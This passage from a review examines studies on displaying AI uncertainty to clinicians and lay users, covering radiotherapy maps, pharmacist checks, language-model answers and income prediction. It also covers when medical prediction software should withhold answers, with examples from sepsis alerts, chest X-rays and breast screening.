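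A colour map on a medical image can show where the software's output is uncertain, which a single number cannot. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues consulted radiotherapy staff, who preferred two colours along an outline to a continuous scale.

### What BASH-GN's 31% refers to

BASH-GN's 31% could refer to a share of similar patients, of the patient's nights, or of the time asleep. The calculator's description in *BASH-GN* (Huo, Quan and colleagues, 2022) supports the first reading, but with several conditions.

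Huo and colleagues trained the calculator on 2,886 people aged 40 or over from the Sleep Heart Health Study, which recorded each participant's sleep at home for one night between 1995 and 1998. They classed people as high risk if the recording showed their breathing stopping or becoming shallow 15 or more times per hour, which covers moderate and severe sleep apnoea. The calculator uses age, sex, body mass index, neck size, high blood pressure and loudness of snoring to predict whether a person is at high risk.

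The result means that, of 100 such people with the same six answers, about 31 would have moderate or severe sleep apnoea on the night of the recording. The other 69 include people with mild sleep apnoea, whose breathing is disturbed between 5 and 15 times an hour, so a doctor would be wrong to conclude that the patient had a 69% chance of normal breathing.

The BASH-GN calculator labels every probability below 42.7% "low risk". Huo and colleagues chose this cut-off to balance the share of affected people the calculator identifies against the share of unaffected people it rules out. At this cut-off, it missed 23% of the people with moderate or severe sleep apnoea in a group not used to train it. About 45% of that group had the condition, so a risk of 31% was below average there, though it might be well above average in a general practice.

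The six answers also leave out things a doctor may know. A patient whose partner has seen them stop breathing at night probably belongs to a group with a higher rate, but BASH-GN does not include this information. If the screen showed the reference group, the doctor could see that the 31% does not reflect the partner's report.

### Colour maps in radiotherapy

*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) tested whether colour maps of model uncertainty change how oncologists correct automatic outlines. Ten networks per organ, trained on different parts of a dataset of 434 patients, outlined the prostate or rectum on magnetic resonance scans. The maps coloured each point from blue to red according to how much the ten networks disagreed.

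Four radiation oncologists at a Swedish hospital, with seven to 18 years' experience, corrected the outlines for 35 patients, first without the map and then, at least four weeks later, with it. They started from the same original outlines both times.

Three oncologists were faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes (15%), from 7 to 6 minutes (14%) and from 6 to 4 minutes (33%). The fourth did not time the work but estimated seven minutes per patient for both rounds.

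In the regions where the networks agreed most closely, the four oncologists together made half as many edits to the prostate outlines as before. Edits to the rectum outlines showed no clear trend. Editing changed most where uncertainty was low, although Rogowski and colleagues had expected the map to draw attention to uncertain regions. They interpret the drop in edits as greater trust in the software.

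Making fewer changes is an improvement only if the omitted changes were unnecessary. Rogowski and colleagues compared the corrected outlines with the software's originals and with each other, but not with an independent reference, so the study cannot show whether the final outlines were better or worse. At least one participant was also concerned that inexperienced oncologists might hesitate to make changes outside the coloured region.

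The oncologists' opinions of the map did not match its apparent effect on them. One did not find it helpful, but had the largest change in ratings, becoming less confident in the final outlines of both organs. Another became slightly more confident. As a group, the oncologists were slightly less confident about the prostate when they had the map, and their confidence about the rectum did not change significantly.

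Every oncologist used the map in the second round, so the study cannot separate the map's effect from that of practice. *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation* (Maruccio, Simões and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for the European radiotherapy congress ESTRO, describes a design that can. Six clinicians corrected outlines for the same ten rectal cancer patients in two sessions, two months apart. In each session they had a map for five patients and none for the other five, and the researchers balanced the order.

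| | Median editing time per patient | Amount of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 4.1 minutes | Similar to that with maps |
| With maps | 4.2 minutes | Similar to that without maps |
| First session | 6.2 minutes | 3.0 cm³ |
| Second session | 3.4 minutes | 1.1 cm³ |

The maps made almost no difference, but the clinicians were 45% faster in the second session. If they had worked without maps in the first session and with maps in the second, as the Swedish oncologists did, the researchers could have credited the maps with the whole 45%, which is more than any of the three savings in the Swedish study. Editing also fell by nearly two thirds, so practice could explain some or all of the drop in changes to the prostate outlines as well.

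Practice may not account for everything Rogowski and colleagues found. Their oncologists made corrections for 35 patients in the first round, so they may already have gained most of the benefit of practice before they saw a map. Practice alone also does not easily explain why they made fewer changes for the prostate but not for the rectum. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an effect of repeating the task. A control group working without the map in both rounds would have let them measure this effect.

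The two studies also used different maps. Maruccio and colleagues used patients for whom five specialists had each drawn an outline independently for earlier research. The researchers picked one outline at random, told the clinicians that software had drawn it, and made the map from the differences between the specialists' outlines. These maps showed where experts disagreed, which a network's map may not do. The clinicians still trusted the maps little and used them mainly to confirm their own decisions. In interviews, they indicated that workload, mood and memory of the earlier session influenced their editing more than the maps did.

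Both studies used good outlines that needed little correction, so neither tested maps on poor outlines, where they should help most. In the Swedish study, the median overlap score between the original and corrected outlines was 0.97 to 0.99 for each oncologist and organ, where 1 means identical. The clinicians in the rectal cancer study thought maps could be useful for poor outlines if they learned to trust the maps. That study could also have missed a small time saving, because it had only six participants and editing times varied widely.

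### Pharmacists checking prescriptions

Checking whether a pill bottle contains the right drug has a single correct answer, while drawing an outline often does not. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues used this task in a randomised trial with 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled bottle with a reference picture, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each judged 100 bottles with AI advice and 100 without.

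Fifteen pharmacists saw the AI's advice, with marks showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 also saw a histogram of the AI's certainty, built from 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Pharmacists had asked for these probabilities in earlier design sessions. The network had identified 98.5% of pills correctly in earlier tests, but Lester and colleagues chose cases that lowered its accuracy to 79% so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes.

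The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision.

| AI advice | Bottles | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct bottle | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a wrong bottle | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject a correct bottle | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept a wrong bottle | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Pharmacists were right about 94.2% of all the bottles with plain advice, 93.1% with the histogram and 91.3% without AI. Compared with plain advice, the histogram led them to accept fewer of the 24 wrong bottles (about 1.2 instead of 2.3) but reject more of the 76 correct ones (about 5.7 instead of 3.5).

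Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram because a wrong drug can seriously harm a patient, while an unnecessary rejection usually means a second check. But wrong bottles are much rarer in a real pharmacy than in the trial. Suppose 15 of 1,000 bottles are wrong and the AI's advice is always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, with the histogram they would catch less than one additional wrong bottle and reject about 50 more correct ones. Pharmacists would have to decide whether this is worthwhile.

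Lester and colleagues also describe the histogram as a safeguard against AI advice to accept a wrong bottle. The evidence for this is thin because each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the 83.3% is 25 right decisions out of 30 and the 76.7% is 23 out of 30. Stronger evidence comes from the 22 wrong bottles that the AI correctly advised rejecting, which gave 330 decisions in each group.

One explanation from Lester and colleagues is that the histogram introduced doubt and made the pharmacists more cautious. This fits their greater reluctance to accept bottles when the AI advised it. It fits less well with the results for the 16 correct bottles that the AI advised rejecting, because pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected fewer of them than pharmacists who saw plain advice. The histogram may have made them doubt the AI's advice to reject these bottles.

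Pharmacists shown the histogram also decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster than those given plain advice, depending on the kind of case. However, the groups were made up of different people, and those shown the histogram were younger, with an average age of about 36 compared with 43. The trial also used different pictures for the work without AI, which could explain some of the difference between unaided and assisted pharmacists.

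### Language-model answers read by lay people

A language model may be less sure of some claims in an answer than of others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether people use an answer differently when they can see which parts are uncertain. The participants were 192 US adults recruited online. All had a degree and had used language models, and none worked in a medical occupation.

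Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers prepared by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Four of the model's answers were right and four were wrong. The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first showed no uncertainty information. The second showed a bar with a single score for the whole answer. The third showed a diagram that scored each argument for and against the main claim. The fourth shaded individual words in darker red where the model was less certain. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

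| Display | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Diagram of arguments | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

The shaded words increased agreement with the model, even though they were meant to show where it might be wrong. Agreement was about six percentage points higher than without uncertainty information, both when the model was right (88.6% compared with 82.7%) and when it was wrong (57.3% compared with 51.7%). Half the answers were wrong, so the extra right and wrong decisions cancelled out, and accuracy hardly changed. People may have assumed the unshaded words were reliable, although the experiment did not test this.

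The diagram made people less likely to check the answer elsewhere. They clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let participants judge the answer's reliability without checking other sources. But participants were no more accurate, so the diagram does not seem to have improved their judgement.

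Both the bar and the diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Part of the problem may be that the uncertainty estimates were poor, since language models often give high confidence to wrong answers. The researchers kept such cases to keep the estimates realistic.

The displays also differed in the source of their uncertainty estimates. The shading used token probabilities, while the bar and diagram used scores the model generated as text. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that this reflects how such systems work in practice, but the experiment cannot show whether people agreed more because of the detail, the red shading or the source of the estimate.

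### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

Software can show how often it has been right before, overall or in similar cases, instead of a confidence score. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared these options in a study of 272 US adults recruited online. In a non-medical task, participants looked at facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and decided whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 people and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

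One group worked without AI. The other four saw the same AI predictions, 80% of which were correct, with different information about how reliable they were.

| What participants saw | Average share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

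Only the groups that saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people did significantly better than the group without AI. Their advantage was between one and two correct decisions out of 40. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

Behzad and colleagues calculated the AI's accuracy for similar people by training a decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree divided people into groups by their characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right in the relevant group. A hospital could give a doctor similar information, such as a sepsis model's accuracy in patients who have recently had surgery. But the tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the AI's mistakes, and few hospitals have as many cases of a rare disease as the researchers had to train it.

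Behzad and colleagues chose the 40 cases so that the AI was wrong in eight. In four of these, the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were low, which gave participants a useful warning. In the other four they were high, so the displays were misleading. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw the confidence score had 39% lower odds of following the AI when it was wrong with low confidence, but 2.8 times the odds when it was wrong with high confidence.

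The display of accuracy for similar people produced the same pattern. It reduced the odds of following an error by 45% when the error came with a warning, but made the odds of following a confident error 1.9 times as high. The two displays did not differ significantly in either situation.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to physicians who use decision support. All four researchers from the original experiment contributed to the article, which describes information about similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original figures do not support this, because people who saw that information followed confident errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. At most, the information may have been less harmful than the confidence score. The experiment's participants were also not physicians,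 and nobody's treatment depended on their answers.

### A planned trial with clinicians

*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a randomised trial planned there that would test intervals directly with clinicians. In May 2026, UCSF listed the trial as not yet accepting participants, so it had no results.

The plan is to recruit 100 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Each would read eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness, estimate the probability of each of five diagnoses, see the output of a simulated AI and then revise the estimates. The AI's predictions would be accurate in half the cases and deliberately misleading in the rest. Participants would also choose and rank tests and treatments.

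The trial would compare predictions with and without a 95% confidence interval. It would also compare an ordinary AI probability with one that takes account of what the clinician already thought. The second approach uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a given AI result occurs in patients with a disease than in patients without it:

New odds = clinician's earlier odds × likelihood ratio

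Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pulmonary embolism, or odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's result is four times as common in patients with embolism as in patients without it, the new odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. A doctor who started at 5% would reach only about 17% with the same result. The ordinary display would show both doctors the same AI probability and leave them to combine it with their own judgement.

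With 100 participants, the researchers expect the trial to have about an 86% chance of detecting the effect they assume for each feature. They will also examine whether either feature helps clinicians recover from a misleading prediction. This may depend on how wide the prediction's interval is. A wide interval could show a doctor that the prediction is unreliable, while a narrow one could make the mistake more convincing, as the high confidence scores did in the income experiment.

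### Effects that recur

The completed experiments do not all measure the same things, and only three of them involved health professionals.

| Study | Time | Reliance | Confidence or trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogowski and colleagues, 4 oncologists | Shorter for three, perhaps through practice | Fewer changes to prostate outlines | Slightly less confidence about the prostate | Not reported |
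| Maruccio and colleagues, 6 clinicians | No difference | No difference in editing | Little trust in the maps | Not reported |
| Lester and colleagues, 30 pharmacists | Shorter than with plain advice | Less willing to accept a bottle on the AI's advice | More trust in the AI | Slightly lower than with plain advice, slightly higher than without AI |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, 192 lay people | No difference | More agreement with shaded words, less checking with the diagram | Less confidence in own answers with two displays | No difference |
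| Behzad and colleagues, 272 lay people | Not reported by display | Depended on the AI's stated confidence, right or wrong | No difference in reported trust | Higher than without AI for two displays |

Showing uncertainty most often changed how much people relied on the AI, an effect that appeared in four of the five studies. The change was not always an improvement, since lay people trusted the AI more when it expressed high confidence, including when it was wrong. Among health professionals, the clearest evidence comes from the pharmacists, who became more reluctant to accept a bottle on the AI's advice. The oncologists also seemed to rely more on the software where the map showed little uncertainty, but practice may explain some of that change.

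Showing uncertainty has not consistently saved clinicians time. The better-controlled radiotherapy study and the experiment with language models found no time savings, and the pharmacists saved a second or two at most. A hospital that wants to buy uncertainty maps to save staff time should therefore ask for a trial in which some clinicians work first with the maps and then without them, while others do the reverse.

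Several participants became less confident in their own decisions when they saw uncertainty information, both with the oncologists' prostate outlines and with two of the language-model displays, although one oncologist became more confident. Lower confidence can be useful if it leads someone to check a doubtful answer, but people who saw the diagram were less confident and checked less.

The evidence that showing uncertainty improves accuracy is weakest for clinicians. Neither radiotherapy study reported whether the corrected outlines were more accurate, and the pharmacists made slightly fewer correct decisions overall with the histogram than with plain advice. Pharmacists with either kind of advice were right more often than those without AI. The income experiment was the only one in which people who saw information about the AI's reliability scored higher than those who saw its prediction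 alone, and the researchers reported a significant gain only over people with no AI. A radiologist can examine the scan and a pharmacist can look at the pill, but someone guessing a stranger's income has little else to go on. An uncertainty display could therefore help lay people more than specialists, but testing this would require a trial with clinicians.

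## Deciding when a model should abstain

Software can withhold an uncertain prediction and leave the case to a clinician. Developers can set a fixed uncertainty threshold, train a second model to choose between the software and the clinician, or have the software withhold predictions for patients unlike those in the training data. All these approaches depend on what clinicians do when they get no prediction.

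### A threshold worked out from costs

A team can derive a threshold from the harm that each mistake does. Suppose an emergency department counts a missed case of sepsis as 10 units of harm, needless treatment as 1 and a clinician's review as 0.4. If a patient's risk of sepsis is p, the average cost of each choice is:

Discharge = 10 × p

Treatment = 1 × (1 − p)

Review = 0.4

Review has a lower expected loss than discharge when p is above 0.04, and a lower expected loss than treatment when p is below 0.60. The software should therefore recommend discharge below 0.04, recommend treatment above 0.60 and refer patients in between for review.

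| Risk of sepsis | Discharge | Treatment | Review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.40 | Discharge |
| 9% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.40 | Review |
| 31% | 3.10 | 0.69 | 0.40 | Review |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Review |
| 70% | 7.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Treatment |

Review reduces expected loss the most, by 0.5 units, at a risk of about 9%, where discharge and treatment have nearly the same expected loss. At a risk of 50%, it reduces expected loss by only 0.1 units. A department that cannot review everyone in the band should therefore start with the patients near 9%. Ranking patients by entropy would put those at 50% first.

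The calculation assumes that the clinician who reviews the case is always right. If the clinician misses a share m of sepsis cases and needlessly treats a share f of the other patients, the cost becomes:

Review = 0.4 + 10 × m × p + f × (1 − p)

If the clinician misses 20% of sepsis cases and needlessly treats 10% of patients without sepsis, review has the lowest expected loss only when the predicted risk of sepsis is between 6% and 17%. For the patient with a 31% risk, the expected loss is 1.09 units with review and 0.69 with immediate treatment. The next table shows how much this range shifts when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

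| Assumption | Risks at which review is cheapest |
|---|---|
| Original costs, review always right | 4% to 60% |
| Review costs 0.8 | 8% to 20% |
| A missed case costs 50 | 0.8% to 60% |
| Clinician misses 20%, needlessly treats 10% | 6% to 17% |
| Clinician misses 40%, needlessly treats 20% | None |

As with net benefit, developers cannot decide alone how much weight to give each kind of error and each abstention. Emergency doctors can judge the harm of delayed antibiotics, managers can say what other work a reviewer would be doing, and patients can say how much they fear a missed infection or an unnecessary hospital stay. If developers choose the range of withheld predictions without them, it can imply unrealistic weights. For example, withholding every prediction between 30% and 70% is the least harmful policy only if a missed case of sepsis does no more harm than needless treatment.

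Kompa and colleagues describe a common version of the calculation in which every wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and abstaining has a fixed penalty between 0 and 1. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the model should withhold any prediction with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. For a yes-or-no question, that means abstaining when the predicted probability of "yes" is between 10% and 90%. Developers can also set a target, such as an error rate of 2% among the predictions shown, and withhold more predictions until the model meets it.

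### Fixed thresholds on medical images

*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* of software that looks for four findings on chest X-rays. The software withholds its answer on a finding when the entropy of the predicted probability is too high. When it withheld 30% of its predictions on one public dataset, its balanced accuracy rose by between 0.07 and 0.09. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sick patients the software identifies and the share of well patients it clears.

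Yesil gives no results for radiologists' readings of the withheld 30%, so the total number of errors is unknown.

An earlier version of the work, *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025), had mixed results. It tested the four findings on three datasets. After the software withheld some predictions, the AUROC of the rest rose in eight of the 12 comparisons and fell in four. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the software withheld 43% of predictions on one dataset, and the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

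The number of referrals was also hard to control. Aperstein and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate images, with a default limit of withholding at most 25% of predictions. The software exceeded that limit in half of the 12 comparisons and withheld 46% in one, so a radiology department that had planned to review a quarter of the predictions could have received nearly half.

Entropy has another drawback when the two errors do unequal harm. With one of the thresholds for an enlarged heart, the software withheld predictions when the probability was between about 27% and 73%. In the sepsis example, with 50% as the dividing line, the same threshold would allow the software to label a patient with a 20% risk "no sepsis". Discharging that patient would result in an average loss of 2 units, five times the loss from a review.

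Most of the predictions withheld under a strict threshold can be wrong, even though the threshold misses most of the model's errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a 2026 study, reports a model that made 34 errors on 1,000 images. The abstention rule withheld only 18 predictions, 12 of which were wrong. Reviewing them would have given a specialist little extra work, but 22 errors remained among the predictions shown.

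Withholding far more predictions does not guarantee safety either. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a model on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of the training images. When the model made predictions for only the quarter of cases where it was most confident, its accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images for which it made a prediction.

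### Learning when to defer

Learned deferral accounts for how good the clinician is at a particular kind of case, which a fixed threshold does not. To do this, developers train a second model on past cases for which they have the software's score, a clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis.

Suppose that for scores between 20 and 40, the software was wrong in 15 of 100 past cases and clinicians were wrong in 8. For scores between 40 and 60, the software was wrong in 30 of 100 and clinicians in 36. A model that refers cases to clinicians only when they are less likely to be wrong would refer the first group and leave the second to the software, even though the software is less certain about the second. A fixed threshold on uncertainty could refer only the second group or both groups, but not the first alone.

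In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and their partners published CoDoC, an influential early system. Using past mammograms from the UK and decisions that radiologists had already made, they calculated that CoDoC would have reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers.

To train such a system, a hospital needs many cases with all three pieces of information, and the past decisions should come from clinicians like those who will receive the referrals.

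Calculations on past decisions also assume that clinicians who know the software has abstained will decide as they would have without any software. A randomised experiment has tested that assumption.

### What clinicians do when a prediction is missing

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, recruited 259 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in nine US states. The participants read descriptions of real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

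Each participant worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 participants to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to see only some. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each hidden prediction. They had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that the message did not indicate a prediction either way.

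The AI made 135 predictions across 45 patients and three conditions, and the researchers chose 28 of them by hand to hide. The AI's accuracy on those 28 averaged only 10%, so the experiment tested how people respond to abstention that is nearly always justified. A real uncertainty score would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

The table gives the results for those 28 combinations of patient and condition.

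| | No AI | All predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition absent but treated | 38% | 53% | 40% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, and hiding them reversed most of that drop. The effect was larger for physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they saw the wrong predictions and was 66% when the predictions were hidden. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% when they saw the wrong predictions and was 63% when the predictions were hidden. The AI's mostly correct predictions also raised accuracy in both randomised groups, from 80% to about 85%.

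When the wrong predictions were hidden, clinicians diagnosed fewer conditions that patients didn't have than when they saw the predictions, but they missed about as many that patients did have. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% with no AI to 46% with hidden predictions, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by 35%, a statistically significant increase.

Among 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, clinicians would make 66 diagnostic errors without AI, 87 when shown wrong predictions and 67 when those predictions are hidden. By this count, abstention prevents nearly all the added errors. The shift matters once errors are weighted as in the sepsis example, with a missed diagnosis counting ten times as much as a needless one. The weighted totals are then 417, 483 and 481, so abstention hardly helps. The estimates of missed diagnoses are too imprecise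 to settle whether it does, but a hospital that looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem.

Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had passed the test of understanding. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions whose scores remained on the screen came to mind more easily. The message may also have made cases seem harder and led clinicians to reason more slowly, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Participants did rate these cases as slightly more difficult, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

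The comparison between the two AI groups is randomised, but the comparison with no AI is weaker because those three cases always came first. Practice, tiredness or a change of pace could have affected the later answers. Participants also knew that no real patient depended on them. Jabbour and colleagues think that more training might reduce the missed diagnoses. Developers could also test a more explicit message, such as "Pneumonia not assessed: please consider it".

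### COMPOSER and unfamiliar patients

A threshold on predicted risk cannot protect a patient whose predicted risk is wrong. If a model trained on adults wrongly gives a child a 2% risk of sepsis, the child falls outside the review band and the software recommends discharge. COMPOSER, the sepsis model that can return "indeterminate", checks for unfamiliar data before it calculates a risk.

Every hour, COMPOSER uses a conformal test to compare the patient's measurements with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. It withholds the risk score if the measurements are unusual compared with both sets. This can happen because the patient is unusual or because entries are missing or wrong.

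Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a simpler neural network that lacked this check. In intensive care at a hospital whose data were not used for training, the simpler network raised 0.296 false alarms per patient per hour, and COMPOSER raised 0.043. In a 20-bed unit, that is a drop from about six an hour to fewer than one. COMPOSER differs from the simpler network in other ways, so the check may not account for the whole reduction.

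Across six groups of patients, a median of only 1.1% of those with sepsis had indeterminate results throughout the hours in which COMPOSER should have predicted it. Repeating the prediction every hour helps, because a patient whose result is indeterminate at two o'clock may get a usable score at three, once the blood tests are back. Software that reads a single scan can't be rerun with new data in this way.

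The University of California San Diego then introduced COMPOSER in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the December 2022 launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. If a patient's score passed the threshold, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts per month, and in over half of the responses, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately.

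| | Before | Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | Observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full package of sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Boussina and colleagues report that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast, or 22 additional survivors. The forecast adjusted for season, patient numbers, severity and other factors. The observed rate fell by only 0.8 points from the earlier period, so more than half of the reported effect depends on the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen.

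The hospitals had no group of patients treated over the same months without the alert, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed, including the training sessions for nurses and the attention a new system attracts. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot firmly establish cause, although they knew of no other improvement project in that period. Mortality fell significantly at one hospital but not at the other.

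A change in who received a diagnosis could also lower the death rate. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had taken blood cultures and given several days of antibiotics, and an alert may prompt both. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If the additional patients were less ill, mortality would fall without any improvement in care. The typical severity score was the same before and after, though, which is evidence against this explanation.

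Even a randomised trial of this alert would not have shown whether abstention helps, because every patient had the version that can abstain. Testing this would require comparing that version with the same model forced to give a score every time. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

The hospital's alert does not clearly distinguish indeterminate cases from low-risk ones, a problem Shashikumar and colleagues had raised earlier. Nurses saw an alert only when the score was high, so they saw nothing whether the risk was low or the score was withheld. Jabbour and colleagues found more missed treatments even when clinicians received an explicit message, and a nurse who sees nothing has even less reason to reconsider the patient.

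### Breast screening by risk score

The strongest trial evidence for letting software decide how much human attention a case receives comes from breast screening in Sweden. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent examinations with low or intermediate risk scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. It also marked suspicious areas on the images. The trial did not use abstention. A human read every mammogram, and the routing used no separate estimate of uncertainty.

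The trial enrolled 105,934 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

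The trial was designed to test whether cancers between screenings would become much more common with AI, and they did not. The rate was lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance.

Choosing scans for a second reading by risk can select different women than choosing them by uncertainty. In this trial, an obvious tumour received two readings because its risk score was high, even though there was little uncertainty about it. A blurred image with a low risk score received only one, although an uncertainty score might have flagged it. The two rankings overlap more than these examples suggest, because breast cancer is so rare among women at screening that nearly all calibrated risks are below 50%, a range in which entropy rises with risk. Disagreement between models or a check for unfamiliar images could still pick out different women, but the trial cannot show whether adding either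 would find more cancers.

The threshold determined how much work radiologists saved. The software, Transpara, scores examinations from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of them at each score. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* that the trial used two readers only for examinations with a score of 10. For 100 women, that means about 110 readings instead of 200, which fits the 44% reduction in workload given in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

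Linköping University Hospital chose to use two readers for scores of 8 to 10, which results in about 130 readings per 100 women. Lyth and colleagues estimated that, with this more cautious threshold, the savings on reading would roughly equal the cost of the software licence. Their model still predicted lower costs overall, because finding cancers earlier would make treatment cheaper.

### Who reads the withheld cases

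The share of cases that software refers to clinicians understates how much work they still have to do. Suppose a radiologist needs 1.5 minutes to read an easy X-ray and 3 minutes to read a hard one, and the software refers the hardest 300 of 1,000. The radiologist reads 30% of the images but still needs 46% of the original time. If a manager cut reading hours by 70%, the remaining staff would have only difficult cases and too little time to read them.

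Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal, and many programmes are short of radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Removing the easy images would make the work less repetitive, but it would also remove the quick decisions between difficult ones. Readers might concentrate better or tire sooner. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues cannot show which, because participants read only nine cases in about 20 minutes. A hospital could find out by recording errors and reading times over whole shifts, before and after it introduces abstention.

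If tired reviewers make more mistakes, the threshold should change with the time of day. In the sepsis example, a clinician who misses 20% of sepsis cases and treats 10% of patients without sepsis should review patients whose predicted risk is between 6% and 17%. If those error rates rise to 30% and 15% late at night, the band narrows to about 8% to 12%. More patients would then fall above the band and be treated without a review, and emergency doctors may prefer to add staff instead.

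Referrals can also rise suddenly when a hospital changes its equipment or begins to treat different patients. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate results and adjusting the model when it increases. Until then, someone still has to review the withheld cases. Clinicians and managers have to agree beforehand how long a referred patient can wait, who takes over when the usual reviewer is busy, and when the hospital should switch the software off.

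## Designing uncertainty estimates with clinicians, from first meeting to routine use

A hospital will struggle to review withheld cases if developers fixed the threshold, the wording and the number of referrals before its staff saw the software. The procedure below orders these choices so that clinicians can change them while changes are still easy to make. It combines steps from several projects, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

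| Stage | Who decides | Risk without clinicians | Risk with poor consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the decision and the possible actions | Staff who make the decision, including nurses and night doctors | The software predicts something nobody can act on | Senior doctors describe work that juniors do |
| Agree on errors and triggers | Clinicians, patients and managers | All errors count equally | One specialist supplies every weight |
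| Choose the form | Clinicians, from what developers can estimate reliably | Developers show whatever their method produces | The group picks the most attractive display |
| Try rough prototypes | Developers and clinicians together | Misreadings go unnoticed | One enthusiast understands it, so the team moves on |
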